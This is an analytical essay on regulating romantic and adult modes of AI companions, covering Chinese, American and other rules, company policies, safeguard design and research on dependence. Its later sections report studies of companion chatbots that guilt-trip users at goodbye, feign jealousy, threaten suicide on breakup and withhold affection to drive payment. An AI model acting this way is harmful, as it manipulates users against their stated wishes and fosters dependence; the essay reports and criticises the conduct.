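The final measures are stricter than the draft on children and looser in several places on adults. The internet regulator's draft (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025) would have let minors use emotional companions with a guardian's consent. The final text bans virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18, and requires parental consent before children under 14 can use other human-like services. It also introduces the fines.

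The biggest change for adults is that the final version drops the draft's requirement for a human to take over the conversation when a user explicitly says they are going to kill or harm themselves. The provider must still intervene and contact someone. Staffing human takeovers for hundreds of millions of users would have been expensive, which may be why the regulators removed the requirement.

The final measures also softened the rules on dependence. Under the draft, providers would have had to assess users' emotions and level of dependence, and intervene in cases of addiction. Providers must still show a pop-up when they notice dependence, but they no longer have a general duty to assess it, so a company that makes little effort to detect dependence may have less to do. The draft would have required providers to use the two-hour message to tell people to pause, but now they only have to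 remind people to watch the time. The final measures also dropped a ban on imitating elderly users' relatives.

The regulators also narrowed the scope from any emotional interaction to *continuing* emotional interaction, and added the exemptions for work and study tools. Carnegie Endowment (2026) had pointed out that the draft might cover only companions or virtually all chatbots, and that its effect would depend heavily on which reading applied. The final wording helps, but it is still hard to say whether the rules cover a general chatbot that someone gradually starts to treat as a boyfriend.

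### Early effects and criticism

The largest companies responded to China's rules by removing companions from their general chatbots. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 5 July, in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*, that ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were withdrawing characters that users had created. Tencent's Yuanbao had already done so on 30 June. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March, though only some of them had a companion.

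The measures did not order these shutdowns, and adults can still use dedicated companion apps. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, a companion app it owns. Sixth Tone's *China's Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) reports that they had three months to move their characters, while Qwen ended its feature at once. One woman had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a character based on her ex-boyfriend and described her use as an addiction. After the shutdown, she moved her data to Maoxiang and paid another platform to build a replacement. Removing the companion did not end her dependence, though her case may not be typical.

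Many users were distressed and angry. *'I still miss him'* (Fu, 2026) reports that some suspect the government wants women to give up AI boyfriends and have children. That is speculation, and the experts Fu interviewed pointed instead to suicides in the United States after conversations with companions. Xinhua's official account of the rules, *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026), cited a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they only wanted to chat with AI, not real people. That may justify the ban on virtual partners for children, but it is weak evidence for restricting adults.

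Just Security supports regulating dependence but criticises how China has done it. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launching a companion and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly ones. The assessment must cover crisis response and time spent on the service, but dependence is not a separate category. A provider could presumably pass without measuring the harm the law is supposed to prevent. Smaller apps also kept running while the big platforms shut their features down, so some users may have moved to services with weaker protections.

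Age checks have gaps even in a country with a national identity system. Maoxiang's privacy policy, updated on the day the law took effect, still described age verification as something the platform "may" require. Children can also register with an adult's phone or identity number.

The objection most relevant to an adult mode is that the measures use too simple a test for deciding who is vulnerable. Two Chinese legal scholars, 董 and 汪 (2026), argue this in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* and propose taking users' mental condition into account. The special protections in the final text are for minors and the elderly, so a depressed 30-year-old gets the same treatment as any other adult until the provider notices that something is wrong. The scholars' proposal would fix this, but it would require companies to examine their users' mental health more closely, which many people would not want from a company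 that hosts their erotic conversations.

### American states focus on suicide and minors

American law is almost the opposite of China's. Adults can generally have explicit conversations with an AI companion, and no state has a general ban on making adults dependent on one.

California's SB 243, signed in 2025, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300*, an operator may not let a companion talk to users without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis line. This requirement applies to both adults and children, whether or not the conversation is explicit.

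The law also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". ZwillGen, a law firm, concludes that keyword searches alone probably won't be enough. This matters for erotic role play, where people may mention death and pain without being in danger, or hint at suicide without using obvious words. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 in damages, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

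Other protections in the California Legislature's *CA SB243* apply only when the operator knows that the user is a minor. At least every three hours, the operator must remind these users to take a break and tell them that the chatbot is not human. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the companion from producing sexually explicit images for them or encouraging them to have sex. The law does not require break reminders for adults, and the operator has to tell them they are talking to an AI only if a reasonable person could be misled. Someone who has just turned on a romantic AI companion in a settings menu probably already knows it is an AI.

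New York's companion law also applies to adults. It requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. Like California's law, it has no separate standard for explicit conversations.

Two laws that take effect on 1 January 2027, Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225, restrict manipulative design tactics such as reward loops and messages in which the companion acts as if the user is abandoning it. Just Security notes that these provisions protect only minors, so they won't stop a companion from guilt-tripping an adult who wants to log off.

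California's newer bills also focus on children. SB 300 would extend the limits on sexual content for minors. SB 1119, a broader bill on companion chatbots and children's safety, passed the state Assembly on 31 August 2026 and went back to the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1119*. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they evaluate the safety of their companions. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had not led to a rule, a settlement or any enforcement.

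### The EU, the UK and Australia

The EU's AI Act requires companions and other chatbots to disclose that they are not human. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Duball's *China's regulation on AI companions takes force*. It covers adults, but not cases where it is already obvious that the user is talking to an AI. The Act also bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. This could cover a companion, sexual or not, that pressures a lonely adult into staying or paying. The ban would be much harder to apply to a companion that people become attached to because it is warm and always available.

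The UK regulates mainly by content. Its 2023 Online Safety Act requires strong age checks for pornography, but the definition excludes text-only material. OpenAI's text-only adult mode might therefore have avoided the age checks that explicit images would require. In February 2026 the government announced plans to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all AI chatbots. Those duties could cover encouragement of suicide, but they include no rule against dependence.

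Since March 2026, Australia's industry codes have required AI companion services to keep children away from sexually explicit material and content that encourages self-harm or suicide, using age checks where necessary. These protections no longer restrict the conversation once a service has established that the user is an adult.

### Apple's 18+ rating

Apps that offer romantic or sexual interaction with an AI will need an 18+ rating in Apple's App Store by January 2027, even if they have no explicit scenes. The rating only affects who can get the app, not how the companion behaves towards adults who use it.

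The rating may also create a problem for general chatbots, because it applies to a whole app, while an adult mode is a setting inside one. A company that adds romance to a chatbot used for homework might have to choose between rating the whole app 18+ and releasing the romantic version separately. A separate app would make it easier to give adults different safeguards, but it could attract the people most interested in an AI partner and remove their other reasons for using a chatbot.

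### What companies allow

Companies have more freedom than these laws might suggest, and they use it very differently. OpenAI is the clearest example of a company whose relationship rules depend on the user's age. Its protections for minors limit sexual and romantic role play, graphic content and depictions of self-harm. In December 2025, OpenAI added principles to its Model Spec under which the model should avoid immersive romantic role play with teenagers, even if it isn't explicit, and encourage them to find support offline. If a teenager is in acute distress, OpenAI may notify a linked parent and, rarely, the police.

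Adults get less protection. OpenAI discourages them from depending on ChatGPT in ways that weaken their relationships with other people, but does not rule out romance in the same way. There are good reasons to give adults more freedom, but the people who grew attached to warm models in the trial by Kirk and colleagues were all adults. A company that uses the same age check to remove the limits on both romance and sex is making two decisions based on age alone.

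Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's consumer AI business, said in October 2025 that the company would not pursue romantic, flirtatious or erotic content, even for adults. Anthropic's usage policy bans erotic chats. Under the company's published principles, its model Claude should support people who rely on it emotionally while caring whether they have other sources of support. Character.AI prohibits explicit sex, and in November 2025 it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters.

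Meta has allowed adults to have romantic role play with its AI characters, and in January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to them. Replika restored erotic role play for existing users a month after removing it in 2023. xAI's January 2025 usage policy bans sexualising children and making pornographic depictions of real people, but it does not ban sex with fictional adults. The policy mostly lists things users may not do, and rules of that kind do not limit how jealous or needy the company's own character can be.

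Among these companies, the ones that allow the most sexual content don't generally have the strictest rules on dependence. The table compares their policies as of early 2026.

| Company | Sexual content for adults | Dependence rule | Crisis rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Erotica only in limited contexts; adult mode on hold | Discourages reliance that displaces other people; stricter for teenagers | Refers users to human help; may alert a teenager's parents |
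| xAI | Allows explicit role play with fictional adults | None in its usage policy | Bans users from promoting serious harm to themselves or others |
| Replika | Allows erotic role play for some adults | Sells romance as a paid feature, with no specific limit | Directs people in crisis to emergency services and helplines |
| Character.AI | Bans explicit sex | Notifies users after an hour; no open-ended chats for under-18s | Shows a pop-up with a suicide helpline |
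| Meta | Allows romance, restricts explicit sex | Parental controls for teenagers | Directs teenagers to expert help instead of discussing self-harm |
| Anthropic | Bans erotic chats | Asks Claude to care whether users have other support | Shows a banner with crisis resources |

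## Choosing between the same, stronger and different safeguards

The companies in that table disagree about sex and dependence, and outside China the law leaves most of the choice to them. A company planning an adult mode could keep its existing safeguards, strengthen them, change how they work, or delay the mode until there is better evidence, and each option has serious defenders.

### Four arguments

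Sam Altman has argued for keeping the safeguards as they are. When his October 2025 announcement caused an uproar, he replied that erotica was just one example of giving adults more freedom and, according to Futurism, added that "we are not loosening any policies related to mental health". His argument assumes that what a chatbot may depict is separate from how it protects the user, and that signs of trouble mean the same thing in a romance as anywhere else. If both assumptions are true, the existing safeguards will work just as well after the company allows explicit scenes, and extra ones would only penalise people for their tastes.

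The premise about content is mostly right, but the one about signs of trouble is much weaker, because a line like "I can't live without you" is ordinary in a love scene and alarming in a conversation about tax returns. Altman's plan also loosened the relationship rules, which his argument doesn't cover.

The case for stronger safeguards is that romantic use carries more serious risks than ordinary companionship, and that those risks may be harder to reduce, as Grohol (2026) argues in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*. The argument assumes that a romance exposes people to more affection and affirmation than other conversations do, and that people lower their guard with a machine. Grohol cites an experiment in which participants reported more symptoms of depression and post-traumatic stress to a computer agent than to a human interviewer, apparently because they didn't fear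 its judgement. On this view, safeguards that are adequate for ordinary chat will be too weak for a romantic companion that the user confides in.

The Next Web's *When the machine asks you to stay* (2026) compares AI intimacy to alcohol, which adults may buy but which comes with age limits, drinking guidelines and warnings. It calls for companies to assess how any intimacy feature affects mental health before it reaches many people. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on social chatbots, suggests that companions may need to remind users during emotional exchanges, not only at the start, that they are talking to a machine.

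The trial by Kirk and colleagues supports the premise about exposure for warmth, but not for sex. Strengthening the same safeguard, however, won't always protect people better. If Mara said she was software every time the conversation became tender, many users would learn to skip the reminder, and some would move to an app without one.

Other researchers give reasons for changing the form of the safeguards. Many signs of trouble in ordinary chat are normal in a romance, such as saying "I miss you" or coming back every evening. A detector built for ordinary chat would therefore raise constant false alarms, and making it less sensitive would cause it to miss people in difficulty.

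*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that similar amounts of use can accompany casual enjoyment, some extra reassurance, or heavy reliance on the AI to manage distress. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link* also warns against equating frequent use with dependence. Pang and colleagues come closest to fully defending a redesign. They want designers to pay attention to where a relationship is heading and to build in some friction and prompts for reflection. One woman they interviewed said that a filter blocking intimate language was "like having a chaperone suddenly kick down the bedroom door". She was complaining about a content restriction, but a badly timed safety message could feel much the same. However, nobody has yet shown that redesigned safeguards work better in a romance.

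OpenAI has held the fourth position, waiting for evidence, since March 2026. Its former head of product safety, Steven Adler, had already made the case for waiting in *Moral hazard*, an op-ed in DT Next. In 2021 Adler's team found that a customer was using OpenAI's models to run a text-based role-playing game in which more than 30% of players' conversations were explicitly sexual. Some involved children or violent abductions, and sometimes the AI introduced these themes itself. OpenAI banned erotic uses after months of debate. Adler writes that the problem was the intensity of users' attachment to chatbots rather than erotica, and that the company had no tools to manage that attachment safely.

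Adler argues that OpenAI should have to show that the mode is safe before releasing it, because the possible harms include death, the company has more information than anyone else, and it has missed known risks before. He also wanted the company to publish regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and complained that its October 2025 figures on suicidal thoughts and psychosis included no earlier numbers for comparison.

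This is a reasonable demand, but nobody can collect long-term evidence on erotic companions unless some adults use them for a long time. OpenAI could study people who already use Replika or Grok, or run a trial with volunteers. A company that does neither is in effect declining to offer the product, which some campaigners would prefer. According to Newsio (2025), the National Center on Sexual Exploitation called sexualised chatbots "inherently risky" and asked OpenAI to reverse its decision. A trial would be unlikely to resolve that objection.

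### The case for leaving adults alone

An adult's sexual fantasies are about as private as anything in life. Nobody checks people's mental health before they buy an erotic novel, go on a date or marry, although human lovers cause a great deal of heartbreak and some are violent. One of the women in Pang and colleagues' study started her AI relationship to cope with a violent ex-partner. At first she made the companion resemble him, then gradually turned it into a supportive partner, and she said this made her calmer at work. She did not have the good human relationship that critics tend to compare AI romance with.

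The case is stronger still for people who have few other options. Grohol thinks romantic AI may benefit people with social anxiety, a physical disability or a history of relationship trauma, and people who live far from others. They can feel desired, practise setting boundaries, and explore parts of their identity that seem too risky to reveal to another person. A married man in a small religious town who thinks he may be gay could work out what he wants in a private conversation without risking his family, his job or his safety. A safeguard that sends his messages to a human reviewer may frighten him more than anything the companion could write.

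Many users would share his fear. *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships* (2026) reports interviews with people who had AI partners, 13 of whom had disclosed personal details such as sexual experiences, traumatic memories and medical conditions as the relationship developed. They worried about shame and social pressure if others saw the chats, and one feared that people could be outed.

Health care institutions can protect people too much. The World Health Organization's account of sexual health, quoted in *Combining rules and dialogue*, includes the possibility of pleasurable and safe sexual experiences as well as freedom from coercion. *Sexuality and sexual boundary violations in healthcare organisations*, a Dutch study of mental health and disability care, observes that many clients struggle with sexuality and intimacy. Their carers need strict rules against abuse, but an institution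 that focuses only on preventing abuse could leave its clients with no sexual life. An adult mode that turned away everyone who seemed fragile would make the same mistake.

The choice of safeguards also raises a question of respect. Several participants in Pang and colleagues' study were relieved that they didn't have to defend their attachments to the interviewers, after earlier researchers had asked whether they were simply too lonely. Pang and colleagues warn against treating affection for an AI as an illness, though they disclose that they belong to the community they studied and may have read the accounts too favourably. But the argument for freedom doesn't depend on every AI romance being good for people, because adults are entitled to make choices that turn out badly.

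This is a strong argument against banning explicit conversations or requiring people to prove they are well enough to have them, but it is much weaker against safeguards that leave the choice with the user. If someone decides at noon to be in bed by eleven, a companion that pleads with them at eleven is interfering with their autonomy. Altman said he wanted ChatGPT to help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and a limit that users set for themselves would fit that description well. The argument also implies that people have a right to privacy from the company, which Altman's version tends to leave out.

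### Why therapists may not have sex with their patients

Psychotherapists spend hours alone with people who confide in them, and some of those people fall in love with them. Their professions ban combining sexual intimacy with care. The American Psychological Association's ethics code, as quoted by the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, states that psychologists "do not engage in sexual intimacies with current therapy clients/patients". The American Medical Association applies the same rule to doctors, on the grounds that such a relationship may exploit the patient's vulnerability, compromise the doctor's objective judgement and ultimately harm the patient.

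Most of these reasons stem from unequal power. *Combining rules and dialogue* concludes that sexual contact between a patient and a professional cannot be consensual because the patient depends on the professional for help. Patients also reveal almost everything to their therapists, who reveal very little in return. *Professional Boundaries and Ethical Obligations in Saudi Arabia* adds that boundaries keep the therapist's role and the limits of the relationship clear to the patient.

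The problem can continue after treatment ends. The AMA objects to relationships with former patients if the doctor uses trust, knowledge or influence gained during treatment. The Indiana Administrative Code's *Sexual misconduct* rule requires psychologists to wait at least two years before starting one, and also forbids them from accepting former sexual partners as patients. This second restriction is the most relevant to an adult mode, where someone may start out with a companion as a lover and only later ask it for help with depression.

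Psychoanalysts call a patient's romantic or sexual feelings for a therapist erotic transference. They think the patient is redirecting feelings from earlier relationships, perhaps a longing for attention from a distant parent. A good therapist neither returns the feelings nor shames the patient for them, and helps the patient understand where they come from. A romantic AI companion returns them immediately. *Techno-emotional projection in human–GenAI relationships* proposes that people with anxious or avoidant attachment are more likely to project emotional needs onto a chatbot, whose adaptive replies create an illusion that the feeling is mutual. This is a theory, not an experimental result, but it might explain why some users find a companion so hard to give up.

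Other clinical ideas support private exploration. In the PLISSIT model, which the psychologist Jack Annon developed for sex therapy in the 1970s, the therapist begins by giving people permission to have the desires they already have. A companion could do that for someone too embarrassed to see a therapist. Grohol also suggests that a steady, caring virtual relationship might help people whose early relationships left them insecure. TechRadar's *‘Being heard and accepted, even by a machine, can be meaningful’* takes its title from an interview with a therapist about AI companions. These are reasons to expect benefits for some people, but none is based on a trial of erotic chatbots.

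### How far the comparison holds

A chatbot has no desires, so it can't seduce a user for its own pleasure or give worse advice because it is infatuated. This removes much of what makes a therapist's misconduct so ugly.

But the company that runs the chatbot does have interests. The Next Web argues that companies introduce intimacy because it keeps people coming back. A company that charges a monthly fee for a romance earns more the longer the user stays, whether or not staying is good for them. That is a milder conflict of interest than a therapist's sexual desire, though it affects every customer.

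The balance of power is also different. Users have forms of control that no patient has. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees compared herself to a film director and said she changed or regenerated replies she didn't like. *Large Language Lovers* (2026) studies how people steer their AI partners and draws parallels with the ways human couples influence each other, such as encouragement and reminders. But the company can delete the partner or change its personality overnight, and the user can do little about it. *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction* (2026) names this power in its title.

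The concern about lost objectivity also applies to AI companions, though in a different form. According to Grohol, language models tend to agree with users, especially those who sound confident or emotionally invested, and people in love are usually both. A designer who tells the model to play an adoring partner strengthens that tendency. Suppose a user asks Mara whether to stop taking an antidepressant because it dulls their sex life. A good doctor would discuss withdrawal symptoms and alternative drugs. The role of adoring partner would push the model toward saying that Mara wants the user just as they are, without the pills.

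The comparison with therapy is most useful here, because users may expect one system to be a lover and to give sound advice. Grohol describes AI as a substitute for a therapist, a friend and a romantic partner, and notes that in practice users move between these roles. Smith, Bradbury and Karney (2025), in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, find that chatbots already share some features of close relationships, such as frequent conversations on many subjects. The roles would overlap most in a general chatbot like ChatGPT, which might explain a user's blood test and play their boyfriend on the same day.

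Still, most people who use an adult mode will not be patients. Someone who spends an evening writing an erotic story with a chatbot isn't in treatment that the sex could disrupt. Therapists also accept a legal and professional duty to each patient, which a company doesn't take on merely by offering a chatbot. Confiding in software therefore doesn't seem enough to rule out an adult's consent to erotica from it.

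The comparison therefore supports separating the roles rather than banning the sex. Therapy needs a ban because a therapist who has slept with a patient can't go back to being only their therapist. A designer, however, can have the software stop speaking as Mara and answer plainly as an AI when the user asks about medication. It is an open question whether a user in the middle of a romance would take this as independent advice or as Mara acting strangely. If they take it as Mara, separating the roles within one conversation won't be enough, and the case for a separate app becomes stronger.

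### Why proof of age doesn't show resilience

Adults have the right to make decisions about sex, and an age check establishes that a user is an adult. It doesn't show how well they would cope if a decision went badly. Someone who is doing well when they pass the check can lose a job, a parent or a marriage a month later, and the check won't detect that change.

Adults also differ greatly in how they respond to companions. In *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence*, Liu, Shih and colleagues (2026) surveyed 666 adults in China, recruited mainly from online communities for AI companions. They measured dependence by asking about trouble cutting down, distress, continued use despite harm, and turning to the AI instead of people. Scores were higher among participants who saw their companion as more human-like and among those who felt it met their psychological needs.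 Together, these two measures accounted for about 39% of the variation in dependence scores. The link with dependence was stronger among people who were lonely or had high attachment anxiety, meaning they worry about being abandoned and want frequent reassurance.

Like the American surveys, this one can't show what caused the dependence, and its sample of enthusiasts doesn't represent Chinese adults in general. But every participant would have passed an age check, and the company couldn't have used the check to identify who scored highest on the scale.

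*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of studies on problematic AI use, also connects anxious attachment with dependence. In one study it covers, anxious attachment affected how strongly closeness to ChatGPT was associated with emotional dependence. An AI lover who is always available and never loses patience seems likely to appeal to a person who needs reassurance, but it might also be good for them. One of Pang and colleagues' interviewees had tested as anxiously attached and believed that her AI relationship had made her attachment style much healthier. Anxious attachment could be common both among the people companions harm most and among those they help most, so it is a poor basis for deciding who should have access.

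### Asking at the door or watching what happens

A company that accepts that adults differ might screen for vulnerable users before they start. It could ask about depression, past suicide attempts, psychosis and loneliness, then refuse anyone whose answers looked worrying. Or it could admit adults without screening and respond to what happens in their conversations.

Entry screening sounds cautious, but the arithmetic is against it. Suppose a million adults apply and 2% of them would come to serious harm. Suppose also that a questionnaire catches 80% of that group and correctly clears 80% of everyone else, which would be impressive for a prediction of this kind. These numbers are invented, but they show the problem:

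*people correctly turned away = 20,000 × 0.8 = 16,000*

*people wrongly turned away = 980,000 × 0.2 = 196,000*

About 12 of every 13 people the company rejected would have been fine, and it would still admit 4,000 people who would come to harm. A real questionnaire would probably do worse, because nobody has worked out which adults AI companions harm. Liu and colleagues stress that their measure has no clinical threshold, so a company that used it would have to invent a cut-off score.

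People would also lie on a questionnaire if their answers determined whether they could see their AI girlfriend. The experiment Grohol cites suggests that people are honest with computers when they have nothing to lose. Here an honest answer could end their access to her, and the people most attached to her would have the strongest reason to lie.

Safeguards that respond to a user's conduct also produce false alarms, because serious trouble is rare in conversations too. But their mistakes usually do less harm, because a false alarm leads to an unnecessary question rather than a permanent refusal, and the system can correct itself as it gets more information. It can also detect when someone who was well in March is in trouble by June.

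The best argument for screening is privacy. A questionnaire collects a few answers once, while a system that responds to conduct has to keep examining a person's most intimate conversations. The model must process those messages anyway to reply, so the extra intrusion depends mostly on what the company does with any warning signs. A user might accept the company using a warning sign to shape the next reply and then discarding it, but be horrified if it stored a risk score under their name and showed the chat to staff. Entry screening also raises a privacy problem, because it attaches a psychiatric record to an erotic account, possibly alongside a passport check.

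Screening does badly on stigma and exclusion. A company that screens users tells those with a history of depression that it considers them unfit for a private fantasy. It would also keep out many of the disabled, traumatised and isolated people whom Grohol expects to benefit. Excluding everyone at risk of depression would have turned away more than half of the male romantic and sexual users in the Wheatley survey. Some of those excluded would presumably go to a service without safeguards.

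A bartender can sensibly refuse another drink to someone who is visibly drunk without asking every customer at the door whether they have ever been depressed. A companion that likewise waits for visible signs of trouble will respond late, and a user may have spent weeks withdrawing from friends before its replies change.

Before the first conversation, companies can explain the risks to every user and let them choose their own limits or warning signs, without excluding anyone. In February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. Unlike China's compulsory emergency contact, this is voluntary, although people who hide an AI romance from everyone they know may be the least likely to name anyone. A company could also ask optional questions about mental health, provided it used the answers only to adjust the support it offered and not to deny anyone access.

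How a person uses a companion is therefore the better basis for most safeguards. Just Security writes, "One person's harmless comfort is another's dependency". A questionnaire completed before the relationship begins can't establish which it will be.

### A rule for each safeguard

None of the four positions works for every safeguard. Altman's argument is sound wherever romance makes no difference, and the argument for a redesign applies only where ordinary signs or responses stop working. A designer can take the safeguards one at a time and ask three questions about each:

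1. Does the mode raise the chance of the harm?
2. Does it hide the signs of the harm?
3. Does it weaken the remedy?

If the answer to all three is no, the safeguard should stay the same. For example, the rule against helping someone build a bomb should not change, because a love affair with Mara gives the user no new reason to want one and makes the request no harder to recognise or refuse. If the mode raises the chance of harm, the company needs stronger safeguards than in ordinary chat. If it hides the signs, the company needs to look for different ones. If it weakens the remedy, the company needs a different response. Some safeguards will need more than one of these changes.

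Hacked chat records are a greater risk in an adult mode, because erotic conversations are ideal material for blackmail. The harm is also harder to detect, since an embarrassed victim may pay and tell nobody, and harder to remedy, because a new password won't help a man whose family has already read his chats. The company should therefore strengthen an ordinary safeguard by storing less chat data and deleting it sooner. It should also add a different safeguard by giving victims a way to report blackmail without describing what they wrote.

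Only long studies with real users can show how much the mode raises the chance of dependence, but testers can check before launch whether it hides warning signs or makes remedies less effective. They can write romantic conversations with and without danger in them, then check what the system detects and how it replies. A company can therefore fix a detector that flags ordinary romantic messages as emergencies before it knows whether sexual conversations cause dependence.

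Under this rule, the company should also delay part of the mode if the possible harm is death and testing shows that the system misses the warning signs in a romance or can't respond to them usefully. The part to delay is the one that causes the failure, which might be the explicit scenes but could just as easily be the character's refusal to stop being in love.

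## Preventing and detecting dependence in a romantic mode

A company can decide how its companion behaves when users try to log off, even though it can't make them less lonely. If the companion pressures people to stay, the company can fix that without monitoring anyone. Identifying dependent users is harder, especially on a romantic service, where users talk about love whether or not they are dependent.

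### Companions that resist goodbyes

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six popular apps respond to a goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say it was leaving. They ran this test 200 times for each app and classified the replies by hand.

On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies to users' goodbyes used emotional manipulation to keep them from leaving. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon, which appeared in about a third of the manipulative replies. Other companions said they would be hurt, demanded an answer or hinted at something the user would miss. Some role-played grabbing the user by the arm. Harvard's *‘I exist solely for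 you, remember?’* (2025) reports an earlier finding by De Freitas that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, so many of these goodbyes are to a romantic partner.

The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies in 200 attempts. A companion can therefore let users leave without manipulating them, although Flourish doesn't have to act as a romantic partner.

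The researchers tested the tactics in an experiment with 1,161 American adults, who chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. All five tactics kept people longer than a neutral farewell, after which participants stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When Jessie said there was one more thing she wanted to say, they stayed for an average of 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When she begged them not to leave, they stayed for 42 seconds.

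Curiosity explained why people stayed after the "one more thing" line, and anger explained some of the extra messages after other tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. Guilt did not explain the results either, but participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes. Guilt might work much better on someone who has had the same companion for a year.

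The paper's headline claim is that manipulation increases engagement up to 14 times. That multiple is so high because people who got a neutral farewell hardly stayed at all. The largest average effect was about 80 seconds, which is too short for anyone to become dependent. But the experiment does show that a companion can get people to go back on a decision they have just made, and a romantic companion could do that every night.

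Customer backlash won't necessarily stop companies from using the most effective tactic, the "one more thing" line. In another experiment, 1,137 adults read one of these farewells and said how they would react. Needy and coercive farewells made them more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, but the "one more thing" line did not. A company that followed its commercial interests might therefore drop the needy and coercive farewells and keep that line.

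### Jealousy, threats and paywalls

In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), 16 people who had been in AI romances between the ages of 18 and 25 described in interviews how their companions treated them. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats. The sample closely resembles the one in Chen and Hiniker's earlier study of AI romance, so the two papers may well describe the same people and shouldn't count as independent evidence.

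When one woman tried to break up with her AI companion, he said he would kill himself if she left. Another woman's companion acted jealous of her human boyfriend, so she started calling the boyfriend her "boy best friend". When she visited the boyfriend, the companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person instead. A third woman's companion would act angry and block her. She used up her free messages winning him back, and then had to pay for more.

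A study of sixteen people can't show how common this is, and participants chose which excerpts to share. The company may not have planned every incident. Another user had created the companion that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill man in a book the woman hadn't read. But the platform still allowed the threat, and she told the researchers she was now afraid to try another AI relationship.

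### Rules for the companion

Some adults want jealousy and desperation in their fiction. Romance novels are full of possessive and pleading lovers, and a rule against all such behaviour would be another content restriction. A better rule would distinguish emotions within a story from pressure on the user's real decisions. Under that rule, a companion could beg the user's character not to board a ship, but would say good night when the user says they need to sleep.

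| Conduct | What an adult might choose as fiction | What the companion should never do |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | One character begs another to stay | Plead, threaten self-harm or hint at secrets when the user wants to log off or break up |
| Jealousy | A possessive lover with invented rivals | Resent the user's real partner, friends or family |
| Exclusivity | Vows of undying love | Claim that only the companion understands the user |
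| Unprompted messages | A good-morning text at a time the user has picked | Complain about being ignored, or keep writing when the user doesn't answer |
| Paid intimacy | A flat subscription, or virtual gifts from a separate shop | Ask for money during a quarrel or a sexual scene, or make affection depend on payment |

A companion should act jealous only if the user has knowingly chosen a jealous character, and one plain instruction should be enough to stop the jealousy. The same limits need to apply to characters that other users have created, or a company could ban emotional blackmail in its own characters while hosting thousands that use it.

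Exclusivity is the hardest of these to judge. One participant told her companion she was afraid of dying alone with her cats. The companion replied that she would meet plenty of people, "and you have me". Chen and Hiniker treat this as fostering co-dependency, but the reply also encouraged her to expect human company, and many people would find it kind. Another companion told a woman that her parents might not understand why a concert meant so much to her, and promised to stand by her even if nobody else understood. This reply is worse because it presents the companion as an ally against her family.

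Chen and Hiniker also object to companions that end nearly every message with a question. Asking how someone's day went is ordinary affection between partners, so banning questions would make the romance feel strange. A company could instead stop the companion from asking a question after a goodbye, and let some conversations end naturally.

In a romantic mode, the companion should follow the user's lead on sex and drop the subject when asked. One woman complained that her companion turned every topic sexual and wouldn't answer her questions until he had indulged his fantasies. When she objected, he said sexuality was part of his nature. Other users want explicit content, and one man chose his app because it could make explicit pictures. But turning on an adult mode does not mean agreeing to sexual talk in every conversation.

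Payment is not exploitative in itself. One man in the study thought his companion was worth $40 because it helped his mental health. The risk comes from making users feel they must keep paying for the relationship or looking after it. Smith and colleagues describe apps that unlock new abilities when people interact more often, and companions that seem to need a visit every day. A romantic mode should have neither feature, and it should not let companions claim to be conscious, because such claims could reinforce delusions as well as attachment.

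Nobody has tested whether these rules prevent dependence. The case for them is that manipulative farewells keep people talking against their stated wishes without adding to their enjoyment, so users would lose little if companies banned these farewells.

### Why affection is a poor warning sign

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users had heightened attachment to ChatGPT and that 0.03% of messages contained possible signs of it. If those users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in five of their messages shows any sign of attachment. If they send more, the share is lower. A system that judges each message separately could easily miss the pattern.

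The updated GPT-5 scored 97% on emotional reliance, OpenAI's term for dependence, up from 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesired replies from it than from GPT-4o on this topic, and OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had dropped by about 80% in real use.

These figures measure how well the model replies to dependence, not how well OpenAI detects it. The standard for a good reply is also uncertain. Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time, but if half the replies were good, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time. Clinicians would probably find romance harder to judge, since it is less clear what a healthy romance with an AI looks like.

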